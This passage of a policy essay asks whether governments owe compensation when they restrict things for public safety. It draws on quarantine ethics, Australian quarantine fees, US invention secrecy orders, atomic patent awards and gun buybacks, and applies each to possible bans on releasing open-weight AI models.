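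Holm's practical argument is that people who expect to lose their livelihood will try to evade quarantine. A government can punish them or reduce the money they lose by complying, but punishment works only if officials can catch offenders. He thinks this is feasible mainly in countries that already watch their citizens closely, so other countries should compensate people for quarantine.

His moral arguments would hold even if payment didn't improve compliance. One starts from the duty not to harm people. The need to stop an epidemic can outweigh this duty, but the state still has a duty to make up for the harm it causes. Once it has decided to quarantine people, it has to choose whether to compensate them, and since compensation doesn't make quarantine less effective, public safety gives no reason to withhold it. Nozick's critics said that a public with the right to stop a risky act owes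 nothing for exercising that right. This argument is a good reply to them because it shows that a sufficient reason for causing a loss may be no reason to leave it uncompensated.

Another argument is about luck. Many egalitarians think society should make up for misfortunes that people couldn't control, but not for gambles they chose to take. Holm imagines someone who catches flu from the next passenger on a crowded bus. The victim chose the bus and the seat, but the sick passenger also chose to go to work, and poor funding made the bus crowded. Holm counts the infection as bad luck despite the victim's choices.

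He also argues that compensating people in quarantine increases total welfare, even when the quarantine already does more good than harm, because each taxpayer gives up very little while someone who has lost a month's wages gains a lot. This assumes that the people who lose out are few and need the money more than taxpayers do, which is usually true of workers in quarantine but not of large AI companies.

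Holm also appeals to a general duty to help people who suffer large losses, and to reciprocity. He concludes that the state should pay for harms of this kind when several conditions hold:

- The measure serves the public, and many people share the benefits.
- The burdens fall on a small number of people.
- There is no particular justification for burdening these people, such as their own responsibility for the danger.
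- They have no specific duty to accept the harm.

### What might cancel the debt

A very poor country may have no money for compensation, and Holm accepts that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. But he thinks a country whose health service treats minor ailments could afford compensation if it made it a priority. He also excludes trivial losses from compensation, such as the pain of an injection or a temperature check at an airport.

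A harder objection is that people already have a moral duty not to infect others, and that nobody should expect payment for doing their duty. Holm accepts that people have this duty but denies that it rules out compensation. He gives the example of a firefighter, who has a duty to attempt rescues. If she were injured, it would be odd to call her a hero and then leave her to cover her own costs. The example is convincing, but it is hard to reconcile with the last condition in his argument, which seems to make compensation depend on having no duty to accept the harm. He probably means that a duty to stay at home doesn't include a duty to bear the whole cost of doing so.

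Holm gives personal responsibility a small role. Someone might catch a disease deliberately to collect compensation, but they would profit only if it exceeded their losses, and anyone tempted to do this would probably be desperate already. He would allow the state to refuse payment if there were clear evidence of such a plan. In less extreme cases, he suspects that people's views about responsibility depend on whether they admire the activity. They would compensate a teacher who caught flu from her pupils, but perhaps not a thrill-seeker who visited an Ebola hospital, although both took a risk.

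### Reciprocity and solidarity

In 2009 the ethicists Viens, Bensimon and Upshur gave reciprocity a larger role. They distinguish whether a government may use quarantine at all from whether it carries out the quarantine acceptably. Preventing an epidemic can justify using quarantine. To carry it out acceptably, they argue, the state must give people a fitting return for what they sacrifice, including pay for missed work, food, a hearing, a right to appeal and clear information about how long the order will last. An order should never be open-ended. Individuals have duties too, such as taking care not to infect others, and the state may refuse compensation to people who ignore these duties.

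On this view, compensation is part of running a quarantine properly, and a quarantine that is run badly enough can stop being justified. Viens and his co-authors cite San Francisco's discrimination against Chinese immigrants during outbreaks in the late 19th and early 20th centuries. Such discrimination could make a quarantine unjustifiable even if it contained the disease.

The size and form of a fitting return are harder to settle. In *Reciprocity and Resources*, Fenton (2021) discusses what the public owes health workers who take extra risks in a pandemic. She follows the philosopher Lawrence Becker, who holds that a return must be proportionate to what the recipient gave, and that the recipient must be able to see it as a good and as a return. Fenton concludes that health workers are entitled to protective equipment, but she doubts that reciprocity entitles them to priority for scarce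 ventilators. By the same test, supervised access to a model's weights would be a more fitting return for a researcher than a small cheque.

Fenton's account also bears on who should pay. Nozick denied that people owe anything for benefits they didn't ask for. Fenton takes up Richard Arneson's reply that nobody can refuse a benefit such as freedom from epidemics, so it makes no sense to wait for consent, and receiving the benefit is enough to create an obligation. If Arneson is right, people abroad who are safer because of an American ban owe something towards its cost. But he was defending duties within a cooperative scheme, and foreigners who had no say in the ban may not belong to one.

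Some public health writers appeal instead to solidarity, the idea that people's well-being is interdependent and that they should face common dangers together. Solidarity also supports compensation, but unlike reciprocity, it doesn't depend on what others do in return. Under reciprocity, a party that cooperates and gets nothing back has grounds to stop. For example, South Africa warned the world about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and many rich countries responded with travel bans on southern Africa. A country that expects such treatment has a reason to report the next variant late. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its own model would have a similar reason to keep quiet if disclosure led straight to a ban without compensation.

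### When a rescue stops being easy

The main opposing view is that people must accept small burdens for one another without payment. In Peter Singer's example, someone who comes across a drowning child has a duty to pull the child out, even if it muddies their clothes. Philosophers call this a duty of easy rescue. Giubilini and colleagues argue that a state is most justified in compelling people when it only makes them do what this duty already requires.

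Giubilini and Savulescu (2019), in *Demandingness and Public Health Ethics*, use this idea to decide when a state owes compensation. Vaccination is almost no burden for most people and usually benefits them, so a state may punish refusal and owes nothing to those who comply. Going without antibiotics for a mild infection, to slow the spread of resistant bacteria, is more painful and carries a small risk of serious illness. The state should reward people for doing this but let them refuse, because the policy can still work if some people refuse. Accepting quarantine is more than morality requires, but a single infected person who refused could start an outbreak. The state may therefore compel quarantine, and must compensate the people it confines.

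So this view matches Holm's on quarantine. It conflicts with the broader claim that the state owes compensation whenever it limits someone's freedom for public health. Giubilini and Savulescu criticise that broader claim.

They don't give a figure for how large a sacrifice the duty can require. In their examples, it requires missing a flight to help someone whose life is in danger but, for many people, not giving a kidney to a stranger. The limit could rise with the stakes, so that people may have to make very large sacrifices to prevent still larger harms, or there could be a fixed ceiling on what morality can demand. They adopt the ceiling as the less controversial assumption, without arguing for it at length. If the limit rises with the stakes, a risk as large as Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 expected deaths a year might require a developer to give up a fortune without compensation.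 *Coercive public health policies need context-specific ethical justifications* (2024) adds that the duty may weaken when the benefit is small compared with the helper's sacrifice, so it could require very little of developers if a ban is ineffective.

For ordinary users, the exact limit on what counts as an easy rescue hardly matters. If the ban prevents serious harm, a hobbyist who loses $200 a year because he can't have the newest open model is still making an easy rescue. A small laboratory that loses several years of work is giving up too much for its sacrifice to count as one.

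Giubilini and Savulescu would base the payment on the gap between what the law demands and what the person ought to do anyway. Someone who may carry a dangerous virus should avoid unnecessary contact even if no law requires it. If, to use invented figures, this caution would cost her $150 and quarantine costs her $1,000, the state would owe her about $850. It should also provide at least food, clean water, sanitation and a way to talk to her family. Giubilini and Savulescu measure the burden by a reasonable public standard, so an unusually strong dislike of staying indoors would not raise the payment.

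Giubilini and colleagues hope that good support can reduce the burden of quarantine enough to make it an easy rescue. Holm is not fully persuaded, partly because someone may die of an infection caught in quarantine, and a later payment can't make up for that.

### Australia's hotel bills

Australia, by contrast, charged people for their own confinement. On 27 March 2020 the government announced that people arriving from abroad would have to spend 14 days under supervision in a hotel or similar facility, and the rule took effect within 48 hours. State and territory governments paid at first, but from July most of them charged a fixed fee of up to 3,220 Australian dollars per adult. They argued that citizens had had enough time to come home and that taxpayers should not bear the whole cost. New South Wales alone had spent 65 million dollars on quarantine in the first half of the year.

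*Reciprocity, Fairness and the Financial Burden of Undertaking COVID-19 Hotel Quarantine* (Pahlman, Williams and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 58 returned citizens and residents aged 19 to 75. Thirty-two of them quarantined after the fees began. The other 26 stayed free of charge, but many of them brought up payment unprompted. The researchers interviewed people by phone or video, typically for about 50 minutes, and looked for common themes in the transcripts.

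Many participants said the fee caused them serious stress. One woman had put $26,000 of flights on her credit cards and then had a month to pay a $3,000 quarantine bill. Others had left jobs abroad and had no work in Australia. People could apply for a waiver or a payment plan, but generally only after the bill arrived, so they travelled without knowing what they would owe. Some also had to buy food because the hotel's meals were inadequate or unsafe for them.

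Participants broadly supported quarantine but disagreed about whether the fee was fair. Some objected that they were paying to protect other people, and one pointed out that prisoners don't pay. Several wanted the fee to depend on income. A man who had chosen to travel abroad during the pandemic thought it was reasonable for him to pay, but he sympathised with people stuck overseas. One woman had tried to return before the fees began, but the Australian consulate had told her to stay put if she was safe, and airlines had cancelled her flights.

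Pahlman and colleagues conclude that the fees violated reciprocity, and that governments should at least avoid adding to the burden of quarantine. They also argue that Australia appears to have broken the International Health Regulations, a binding treaty that forbids states from charging travellers for quarantine that protects public health. The interviews are good evidence that a flat fee can hurt people badly, but they can't show how often it did. Most participants came through social media, particularly Facebook groups about hotel quarantine, where people with grievances are probably overrepresented. *Experiences of risk in Australian hotel quarantine* (2022), which uses the same interviews, explains that policy changes and news reports prompted each round of recruitment. The sample also excludes people who couldn't afford to return at all, so it may miss the worst effect of the fee.

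The nearest equivalent for AI would be to make a developer pay for the government tests that determine whether it may publish its model. That seems easier to defend than charging travellers for hotel quarantine, at least if the developer is a large company, because the developer chose to build the model, while most of the travellers only wanted to go home.

### Whether pay raises compliance

The practical argument for compensation depends on people being more likely to stay at home if they don't lose money by it. The clearest figures come from Israel. For *Income assurances are a crucial factor in determining public compliance* (2020), Bodas and Peleg surveyed 563 adults in late February 2020 and a different sample of 511 in March. They asked whether people would obey a medical official's request to quarantine themselves, first if the state made up their lost wages and then if it didn't.

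| | Would comply with pay | Would comply without pay | Would refuse without pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2020 | 94% | Under 57% | About 11% |
| March 2020 | 95.5% | 71.4% | About 7% |

When pay was removed, many more people became unsure than refused outright. The effect also shrank as the outbreak grew, from five confirmed cases in Israel at the time of the first survey to 677 at the second. In the two surveys combined, 37% of people with jobs would not commit to staying at home without pay, compared with 20% of the unemployed, as one would expect if wages were the reason. But people were only saying what they would do under a hypothetical order. Each person also answered the questions with and without pay one straight after the other, which may have exaggerated the difference.

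Evidence about behaviour is weaker. Kavanagh, Mason and colleagues (2012), in *Leave entitlements, time off work and the household financial impacts of quarantine*, studied 133 households during an outbreak of H1N1 flu. In 88% of households with access to sick leave or carer's leave, everyone in quarantine stayed at home for most of the time every day, compared with 75% of households without it. After the researchers adjusted for family structure and education, this difference could have been due to chance, and they found no clear link between leave and any other measure of compliance. With so few households, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also examined leave entitlements rather than government payments.

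Poorer workers have the most reason to break quarantine rules. Blake, Blendon and Viswanath (2010), in *Employment and Compliance with Pandemic Influenza Mitigation Recommendations*, found that even seven to ten days away from work would cause problems for low-income Americans. This suggests that a modest payment to poorer workers might improve compliance more than a generous payment to everyone.

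Viens and his co-authors point to Toronto's 2003 SARS outbreak, when about 30,000 people quarantined voluntarily and officials had to issue only 22 detention orders. They think state support helped, but admit that nobody can measure how much. In studies of the outbreak, people gave civic duty as their main reason for complying. The evidence makes it likely that pay helps people who can't afford to miss work, but it doesn't show how much.

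### A withheld download is not a locked door

Quarantine takes far more away from people than a ban on publishing weights does. A person in quarantine can't go to work or visit her family, whereas someone who can't download the newest model can use a hosted one or an older open one. Most users of open models therefore lose far less than what would warrant compensation in quarantine. Nozick's principle of compensation for disadvantage leads to much the same result.

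Holm's argument also assumes that the burden falls on a few people. A ban on a popular open model might affect millions of users, most of whom it would also protect. They would be more like people in a general lockdown than in quarantine. If the government paid every user the same amount out of taxes, it would largely be giving people their own money back. Payment makes more sense for those who lose much more than average, such as a company that has to rebuild its product.

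Someone who may carry a virus hasn't chosen to be dangerous and may not know whether she is. An honest user of an open model knows that he won't attack anyone but can't prove it, so in one way he is more clearly innocent than she is. The developer differs from both because the danger depends on its decision to publish, while nobody can get rid of a virus by deciding to. Holm's point about luck might still help a developer that discovered a dangerous ability only after training, but it would give little help to one that had already seen the same ability in similar models.

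If there were a quick, reliable test for infection, it would be hard to justify quarantining healthy people for two weeks, however much the state paid them. Nobody can test the intentions of everyone who downloads an openly released model, but a provider can vet researchers who apply for supervised access. Where vetting works, governments should offer this access before they consider cash compensation.

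The practical argument for paying people is weak for would-be users, because they can't evade a ban by downloading a model that nobody has published. It is stronger for people who already hold copies, if a government orders them to delete the files. Officials would struggle to detect disobedience, as they do when they order owners to surrender banned guns, and payment might encourage compliance.

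Quarantine also has a time limit, set by the disease's incubation period, so a government can estimate the cost of compensation in advance. At Canada's SARS rate, two weeks of compensation for a full-time worker cost 800 Canadian dollars. The danger of publishing a model may fall as companies patch their software or as similar models appear, but nobody can predict when. Models also become outdated quickly, so developers have a stronger complaint than travellers about the length of a restriction. A government could partly address this complaint by setting an expiry date and requiring officials to give new evidence for each extension.

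## Secrecy orders on inventions

A restriction with an expiry date can still last for years. An American secrecy order on an invention lapses after a year unless a government agency renews it, but the agency can renew it any number of times. Gerald Ross applied in October 1977 for a patent on a way to defeat radio jamming and received it in June 2014, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks government secrecy.

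The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 authorizes these orders. The Act is a useful precedent for AI because it lets the government stop people from publishing dangerous technical knowledge and gives those people a right to claim compensation. But few private inventors have received any money.

### Who can order secrecy

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time in exchange for revealing how it works. If the invention has military uses, publishing it could also help an enemy build it. *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, in Title 35 of the U.S. Code, gives government agencies two ways to prevent this. If the government has a property interest in the invention, for example because it paid for the research, the head of an interested agency only has to believe that publication *might* harm national security. For a private invention, the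 Commissioner of Patents shows any application that raises security concerns to the defence agencies, and one of them must conclude that publication *would* be harmful. The commissioner must then issue a secrecy order.

*Patent Secrecy Orders* (Maune, 2012) describes the list that officials use to screen patent applications. The list includes batteries, gyroscopes and titanium alloys, so an order can surprise an inventor who was thinking only of civilian customers.

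The order forbids the inventor to reveal the invention to anyone who didn't already know about it, or to seek a patent abroad without permission. The mildest type works like an export control and lets the inventor show the invention to Americans for business purposes. The strictest treats the application as classified. An inventor who breaks the order can lose the patent and every claim against the government over the invention, and a deliberate breach can bring a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Inventors can ask the commissioner to lift an order and can appeal a refusal to the Secretary of Commerce.

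At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force. Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show that agencies imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before, and lifted 40. *Your patent sucks*, a video about patents and a weaker source, gives a total of 6,543 for fiscal 2025. Few of the orders affect private inventors, who received none of the new orders in 2024 and only 25 of the 125 in 2023.

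### From the claim to the courtroom

Section 183 of the Act sets out the right to compensation. A claim normally goes through these steps:

1. The Patent Office finds that the invention deserves a patent and tells the applicant that only the secrecy order stands in the way. An inventor whose application fails gets nothing, however much the order cost.
2. The inventor applies to the agency that asked for the order. The claim can cover damage caused by secrecy, the government's own use of the invention, or both.
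3. The agency may settle the whole claim. A settlement is final, even if the invention later turns out to be worth far more.
4. If the two sides can't agree, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers just.
5. The inventor can then sue for the rest, either in the Court of Federal Claims or in the nearest federal district court.

Suppose the agency values the loss at $400,000 and the inventor values it at $600,000. The agency may pay at most $300,000, and the inventor must sue for the other $300,000, including $100,000 that the agency agrees is due. This pressures inventors to settle. They can instead wait for the patent and sue in the Court of Federal Claims without applying to the agency first, but the wait may last decades. The U.S. Code gives no right to sue to inventors who were full-time federal employees when they made the invention.

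The agency that imposed the order also assesses the inventor's loss, and the Act sets no deadline for it to respond to a claim. Maune recounts that the Army gave the inventor James Linick no substantive reply for nearly three years. When Linick sued, the government argued that he should have completed the agency process first. The court disagreed, but another court had told an inventor that nine months was too short a wait before suing. Maune proposes a limit of two years, which seems reasonable.

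A 1917 law paid inventors only if they offered their inventions to the government and the government used them. The first draft of the 1951 Act also covered only use, not secrecy itself. In *Weiss v. United States* (2001), the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts attributed the later addition of compensation for secrecy to the aircraft industry and the Defense Department. The department had never received a claim for secrecy alone under the earlier law, and its witness told Congress that it should be willing to consider "the few that might arise".

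Maune reports that inventors filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department between 1945 and 1979, and that nine of them led to payment.

### Three claims for damage from secrecy

James Constant, Richard Weiss and the couple Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic all sued after secrecy orders on their inventions.

| Inventor | Time under secrecy | Sought | Obtained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 15 months | About $232,000, plus losses he didn't price | Nothing |
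| Weiss and partners | Up to 5 years 8 months | No sum given in the judgments | Nothing |
| The Damnjanovics | At least 5 years | No sum given in the complaint | $63,000 |

Constant, a radar engineer, had designed a label that radar could read on passing trucks, railway cars and shipping containers. He claimed $165,523 in lost profits, $62,184 in business losses and about $4,700 for fighting the secrecy order. He argued that the order had kept him out of the market at the critical moment, before large companies took it over. The United States Court of Claims dismissed all of his claims in *Constant v. United States* in 1982.

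The court doubted that Constant had lost any business because of the secrecy order. Two banks had refused him loans without mentioning it. American railways were already fitting a rival system, and a study found that system's labels on 92% of the freight cars it sampled in July 1971. The order let Constant show his design to federal agencies, and they turned it down too. He had no working prototype at the time and never asked for permission to approach particular customers. One railway association returned his proposal because of the order, but the court wanted evidence that the association would otherwise have paid for the work. The court also held that the Act doesn't cover the cost of contesting an order, so an inventor must pay for the challenge even if it succeeds.

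Weiss had invented a way to measure the forces on an aircraft's wing using optical fibres inside the wing. He offered a press release and a newspaper article as evidence that the idea was valuable. The district court found that he had proved "a bright idea" but not a valuable one, because he named no customer or licensee and couldn't show that anybody would have used the invention if there had been no secrecy order. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit agreed in *Weiss v. United States* (2002).

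The courts require what an official at the hearings on the 1951 Act called "real concrete evidence of damage." An inventor has to show that a buyer existed and would have paid, and that secrecy prevented the sale. Even a long delay isn't enough. Honeywell's patent application for night-vision goggles spent about 14 years under secrecy. Courthouse News reports that the company's claim failed because it was based on the rejection of a newer application that didn't derive from the original.

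Damnjanovic and Damnjanovic (2014) challenged this standard in *Complaint and Jury Demand* after the Air Force took nearly two years to reject their claim in full. They argued that the Act requires inventors to prove lost sales but forbids the marketing that would produce the proof. They also claimed a violation of free speech. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2016), the judge rejected that claim in 2015 because the government had lifted the orders and the injury was in the past. The parties then settled, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Entering Judgment* (2015) awarded the couple a lump sum of $63,000. Financial Advisor's *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret* calls this a rare payment to private inventors and says it ended a lawsuit that could have threatened the Act.

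The Damnjanovics' argument is strong where an order forbids all contact with customers. It would have helped Constant and Weiss less, because Weiss could speak to any American with a legitimate business interest and Constant could have asked for a permit to do so.

Maune also argues that the government can't call a secret invention worthless without admitting that the secrecy order was a mistake. This doesn't follow, because an invention might help an enemy and still have no civilian buyers, just as an AI model might help criminals without earning its developer anything.

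Claims for government use are easier to price. Farrand Optical developed a new sight for the Air Force and shared its engineering plans with a second manufacturer at the government's request. The Defense Department offered $30,000 in 1954, which the company called "grossly inadequate". Farrand later won a judgment of more than $650,000 for the sights the second manufacturer had sold to the Air Force, according to the law review note *Patents-Procedure-Applicability of Invention Secrecy Act Where Government Use of Invention is Authorized*. The case went to appeal, so the company may not have kept that sum. But the court could multiply a royalty by the number of sights sold, whereas Constant could only estimate what he might have sold.

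### Payment for atomic inventions

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 sets a stricter rule for nuclear weapons. It forbids patents on inventions that are useful only in atomic weapons, so an inventor can't expect a patent even after the secrecy ends. Congress first imposed this ban in 1946 and promised just compensation to people whose existing patents it revoked.

The 1954 Act provided for a Patent Compensation Board to handle claims. Inventors can ask for compensation for a revoked patent or, in some cases, request a royalty. An inventor who has no right to either can apply for an award, which the government may refuse. In setting a royalty, officials consider how useful, new and important the invention is, and whether federal money paid for the research. They may also consider what the invention cost to develop. In 1953, under the earlier law, the government paid $300,000 to Enrico Fermi and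 the other holders of a patent on slowing down neutrons, a process essential to nuclear reactors.

Awards are open only to inventors who have reported their discoveries to the government, which gives them a reason to come forward. An inventor doesn't have to identify a private customer lost because of secrecy, which would be impossible for a bomb component that nobody could legally buy. Maune proposes using similar standards for all secrecy orders and paying inventors at least their patent fees and legal costs. That would help people like the Damnjanovics, but it would also pay for ideas that would never have sold. Someone would have to judge an invention's importance without a market price, probably in secret.

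### Two publishers who received nothing

The Atomic Energy Act has no procedure for compensating journalists. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked from public sources and interviews, without access to classified documents. The government sued under the Act, and in March a federal judge blocked publication. The government dropped the case in September after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the article appeared in November. The magazine received no compensation for the six months it was barred from publishing the article.

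Court procedure made payment even less likely. A private company that wins a preliminary injunction normally has to put up money to cover the other side's losses if the injunction proves wrong. The federal rules exempt the United States from this requirement.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, faced a different restriction in the 1990s when he wanted to publish his encryption program, Snuffle, online. The government then classed strong encryption as a munition, and the news site SAN (2026) recounts that Bernstein would have had to register as an arms dealer and get a licence before publishing. He sued, and a federal judge ruled that computer code is speech. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in California found the publishing restrictions unconstitutional, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing,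 and the case ended without a final ruling on appeal. Bernstein could eventually publish, but nobody paid him for the years of delay.

### Why Congress paid inventors but not publishers

One partial explanation is that a patent is property and an article isn't. The Patent Office has already approved the invention when a section 183 claim begins, so the order withholds a specific right that the inventor would otherwise have. But courts have held that a secrecy order is not in itself a taking of property, so these inventors rely on a right to compensation that Congress chose to give them. An author's copyright is also property, yet *The Progressive* received nothing for being unable to use its article.

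The government's own use of inventions better explains why only inventors are paid. When an army builds a sight from a secret design, the public gets a product that it would otherwise have had to buy, whereas a government that silences a magazine gets only the silence. The Damnjanovics argued that keeping their invention away from enemies was itself a use, and Weiss compared his secrecy order to an exclusive option on his patent. The courts rejected Weiss's version because the government can always take property if it pays for it, and having that power does the inventor no damage. The argument is stronger morally than legally, since the public benefits from the inventor's silence. But it would apply equally to Morland and Bernstein, so it can't justify paying only inventors.

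The best practical reason for the difference is probably that compensation gives inventors some incentive to keep applying for patents. The Invention Secrecy Act applies only to people who file patent applications, and Maune warns that inventors who expect unfair treatment may keep their work as trade secrets instead. The government would then never see it. A magazine doesn't need the government's approval to print an article, so a promise of payment wouldn't bring officials any information they lacked.

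Free-speech law also focuses on lifting the restraint rather than paying compensation, partly because people don't want the government to be able to buy the right to censor. But when a restraint is lawful, refusing to pay makes censorship even cheaper for the government. Some speech is also sold, as copies of *The Progressive* were. Bernstein is a better example of someone with no sales to lose, because he wanted to publish his program for anyone to use.

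Model weights don't fit neatly into either category. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment's protection of free speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. They emphasise that the *Bernstein* rulings don't bind other courts and dealt with software used in academic research. The appeals panel distinguished source code, which programmers read, from the machine instructions that only a computer uses. Weights are closer to machine instructions, since even experts can't read them like a text. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open and argues that any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections anyway. A developer that loses the free-speech argument might have no right to get the ban lifted, as a publisher would, or to be paid, as an inventor would.

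### Proving a loss from unpublished weights

The Invention Secrecy Act would rarely apply to a model directly, because developers seldom seek patents on weights. If Congress banned open releases, it could copy the Act's compensation provision, section 183, and the case law on that section gives a good idea of who would be paid.

A developer that planned to give its weights away would lose no sales of the weights, so it would have to claim for the services it expected to sell around them, such as hosting or technical support, and show that customers would have signed up. Download figures for its earlier models would be better evidence than Weiss's newspaper article, but they measure demand for a free product. The developer would also have to show that the ban had caused its loss. If several similar open models were already available, a court might conclude, as the court did about Constant's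 railway labels, that the customers had gone elsewhere.

The developer has one advantage over the Damnjanovics. It can still demonstrate the model and sell access, so it can collect evidence of demand that inventors under strict secrecy orders cannot. However, every paying customer it finds this way reduces the loss it can claim.

The easiest losses to prove are the costs of a cancelled release. Maune separates the cost of abandoning a project, for which there are receipts, from the loss of a future market, which is usually estimated from experts' guesses. Suppose a developer spent $30 million on training and $600,000 on preparing a public release, and hoped to earn $5 million from support contracts but had signed none. Under the *Constant* standard, it would probably recover at most the $600,000, because it still has the model it trained and the $5 million is speculative.

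A board using the atomic standards could also consider the $30 million and the model's importance, so it might award much more. It should then subtract whatever the developer can earn from selling access. This approach would favour a university laboratory whose model is very important to other researchers but earns nothing.

The best feature for an AI law to copy is the link between payment and disclosure. A government could promise to cover documented release costs if a developer submits its model for testing before publication and officials then forbid the release. A developer that published without waiting would lose its claim, just as an inventor who breaks a secrecy order does. But the promise would have to be credible. Inventors who know that the Defense Department paid only nine claims in 34 years have little to lose by forfeiting theirs, and the threat of prison probably does more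 to keep them quiet.

Under Section 183, only the applicant and those who take over the applicant's rights can claim compensation, not people who would have used the invention. A railway that might have saved money with Constant's labels therefore had no case. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists told Bloomberg that most inventions released from secrecy are quite ordinary, which suggests that the public loses little, though the inventions that remain secret may be more important. Daniel Gross's 2019 working paper *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* examined more than 11,000 secrecy orders from the Second World War and found that they led to fewer later inventions that built on the secret ones.

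The users of open models are in the same position as those later inventors. A startup that had planned to build on an unpublished model would struggle to prove what it would have earned. It might be able to show what it paid for a substitute, which is firmer evidence than Constant had, but a law modelled on section 183 would not let it claim compensation.

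## Gun bans with and without payment

A gun ban takes away something people already keep at home, whereas a secrecy order stops an inventor from publishing. Many people own the banned object, very few would misuse it, and officials can't tell in advance who will. People who have downloaded an open-weight model are in much the same position. Australia and New Zealand bought the guns they banned, but the United States made people destroy a rifle attachment called a bump stock and paid them nothing.

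### Australia in 1996 and New Zealand in 2019

On 28 April 1996 a man killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within two weeks Australia's federal and state governments agreed to ban pump-action shotguns and most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, and to buy them from their owners. Over about a year people handed in some 640,000 guns, commonly estimated at about a fifth of all those in the country. Owners received a little over A$300 million, or around A$500 a gun.

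Taxpayers covered the cost through the Medicare levy, an income tax for health care, which rose from 1.5% to 1.7% for one year. Someone who earned A$35,000 paid an extra A$70. This came unusually close to Nozick's rule that those a ban makes safer should compensate those it restricts.

Australia's states could probably have confiscated the guns, so the decision to pay was at least partly political. People often attribute the payments to the constitution's requirement that the federal parliament acquire property only on "just terms". But the state parliaments passed the bans, and the clause doesn't bind them. The High Court confirmed in 2001 that a state may take property without full payment.

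New Zealand paid owners for banned guns even though it has no constitutional guarantee of compensation. After a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019, Parliament banned most semi-automatic firearms within a month. The police published a list of prices by make and model. Owners received 95% of the listed price for a gun in new or nearly new condition, 70% for a used one and 25% for one in poor condition, regardless of its sentimental value.

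In 2020 New Zealand's Auditor-General reported that the police had collected about 61,000 newly banned firearms and paid about NZ$120 million for firearms and parts. Nobody knows how many owners complied, because the country had not registered most of these guns. Estimates of the number in circulation ran from 55,000 to 240,000, so the police may have collected nearly all of them or only about a quarter.

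### The Australian and Canadian programmes of 2026

Australia began a new gun buyback after two gunmen killed 15 people at a Jewish festival on Bondi Beach in Sydney on 14 December 2025. The attackers used legally obtained guns, according to The Straits Times' *Australia’s capital to join gun buyback scheme* (2026). The federal parliament passed the necessary laws in January, but negotiations over money delayed the states and territories from joining. By late August only two of the eight, New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory, had joined. Xinhua's *Australian capital joins gun buyback scheme* (2026) reports that the federal government will pay 75% of the capital's buyback and administrative costs and the whole cost of destroying the guns.

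New South Wales planned to start its gun buyback on 2 November, paying up to A$1,000 a gun, and to offer up to A$10,000 for more valuable firearms from early 2027. The state now restricts several types of fast-firing gun more tightly and generally limits each person to four firearms, according to Outlook India's *Australian PM Albanese Announces November Start For Major Gun Buyback Scheme* (2026). Most owners should lose less from the limit on numbers than from a ban on a type of gun, because a collector with six rifles can hand in the two he values least.

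Canada banned about 1,500 models of "assault-style" firearm in May 2020 and had extended the ban to more than 2,500 by March 2025, but did not open its payment programme to individual owners until January 2026. Owners had until 31 March to declare their guns, and officials had set aside nearly C$250 million, enough for an estimated 136,000 guns at about C$1,800 each, according to Global News' *Canada launches compensation program for banned assault-style firearms* (2026). Owners declared just over 68,000, about half that number. Businesses had claimed for about 62,000 more, in addition to the 12,000 the government had already bought from them, according to Public Safety Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026). Several provinces opposed the programme.

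In March 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear a challenge to the 2020 ban. The Yukon Government (2026) doesn't expect a ruling before mid-2027. Ottawa extended its amnesty, which protects owners from prosecution, until 90 days after the ruling, but it didn't reopen the offer of payment. Owners of guns banned in 2020 therefore had to decide whether to declare them without knowing how the Court would rule. Those who declared a gun will have the money whatever the Court decides. The others may keep their guns if the Court strikes down the ban, but will probably get nothing if it upholds it. *Will Ottawa force gun owners to surrender firearms without pay?* (Dhaliwal, 2026), an article in a conservative outlet, reports that in late October the minister in charge said the programme was nearly over, and a gun owners' group accused the government of abandoning its promises.

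### Bump stocks

A bump stock replaces the fixed stock of a semi-automatic rifle with a sliding one. Recoil drives the rifle back and forth against the shooter's finger, so it fires almost as fast as a machine gun. Federal law has banned private possession of new machine guns since 1986. But between 2008 and 2017, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) said in ten letters that various bump stocks were not machine guns.

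In October 2017 a man who had fitted bump stocks to his rifles killed 58 people at a concert in Las Vegas. In December 2018 the government reversed the ATF's position and gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender the devices, without payment. Officials estimated that Americans had bought between 280,000 and 520,000 bump stocks. One dealer, RW Arms, destroyed 73,462. Its co-founder told The Washington Times (2019) that bump stocks had made up about 40% of the company's business.

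RW Arms and others sued for compensation under the Takings Clause. In *Modern Sportsman v. United States* (2019), Judge Loren Smith of the Court of Federal Claims sympathised with them because they had relied on the ATF's own view of the law. Between private parties, he wrote, such reliance would earn them compensation. But he held that the clause didn't apply, because when the government removes property to protect the public, it does not take that property for "public use", and otherwise it would have to "regulate by purchase".

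In 2021 a federal appeals court upheld the result for a narrower reason, explained in the related case *McCutchen v. United States*. Congress had banned new machine guns before anyone made these bump stocks. If the 2018 rule interpreted that ban correctly, as the owners conceded for the purposes of their claim, the owners had never had a right to keep the devices. They couldn't rely on the ATF's letters, because the agency's public handbook warned that it could later correct a classification.

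The appeals judges did not decide whether Smith's reasoning was right, but they saw a serious problem with it. The Supreme Court has said that "public use" extends as far as the police power, the state's authority to restrict property and conduct for public safety and welfare. So if no use of the police power counted as a taking, it is hard to see when the government would ever have to pay.

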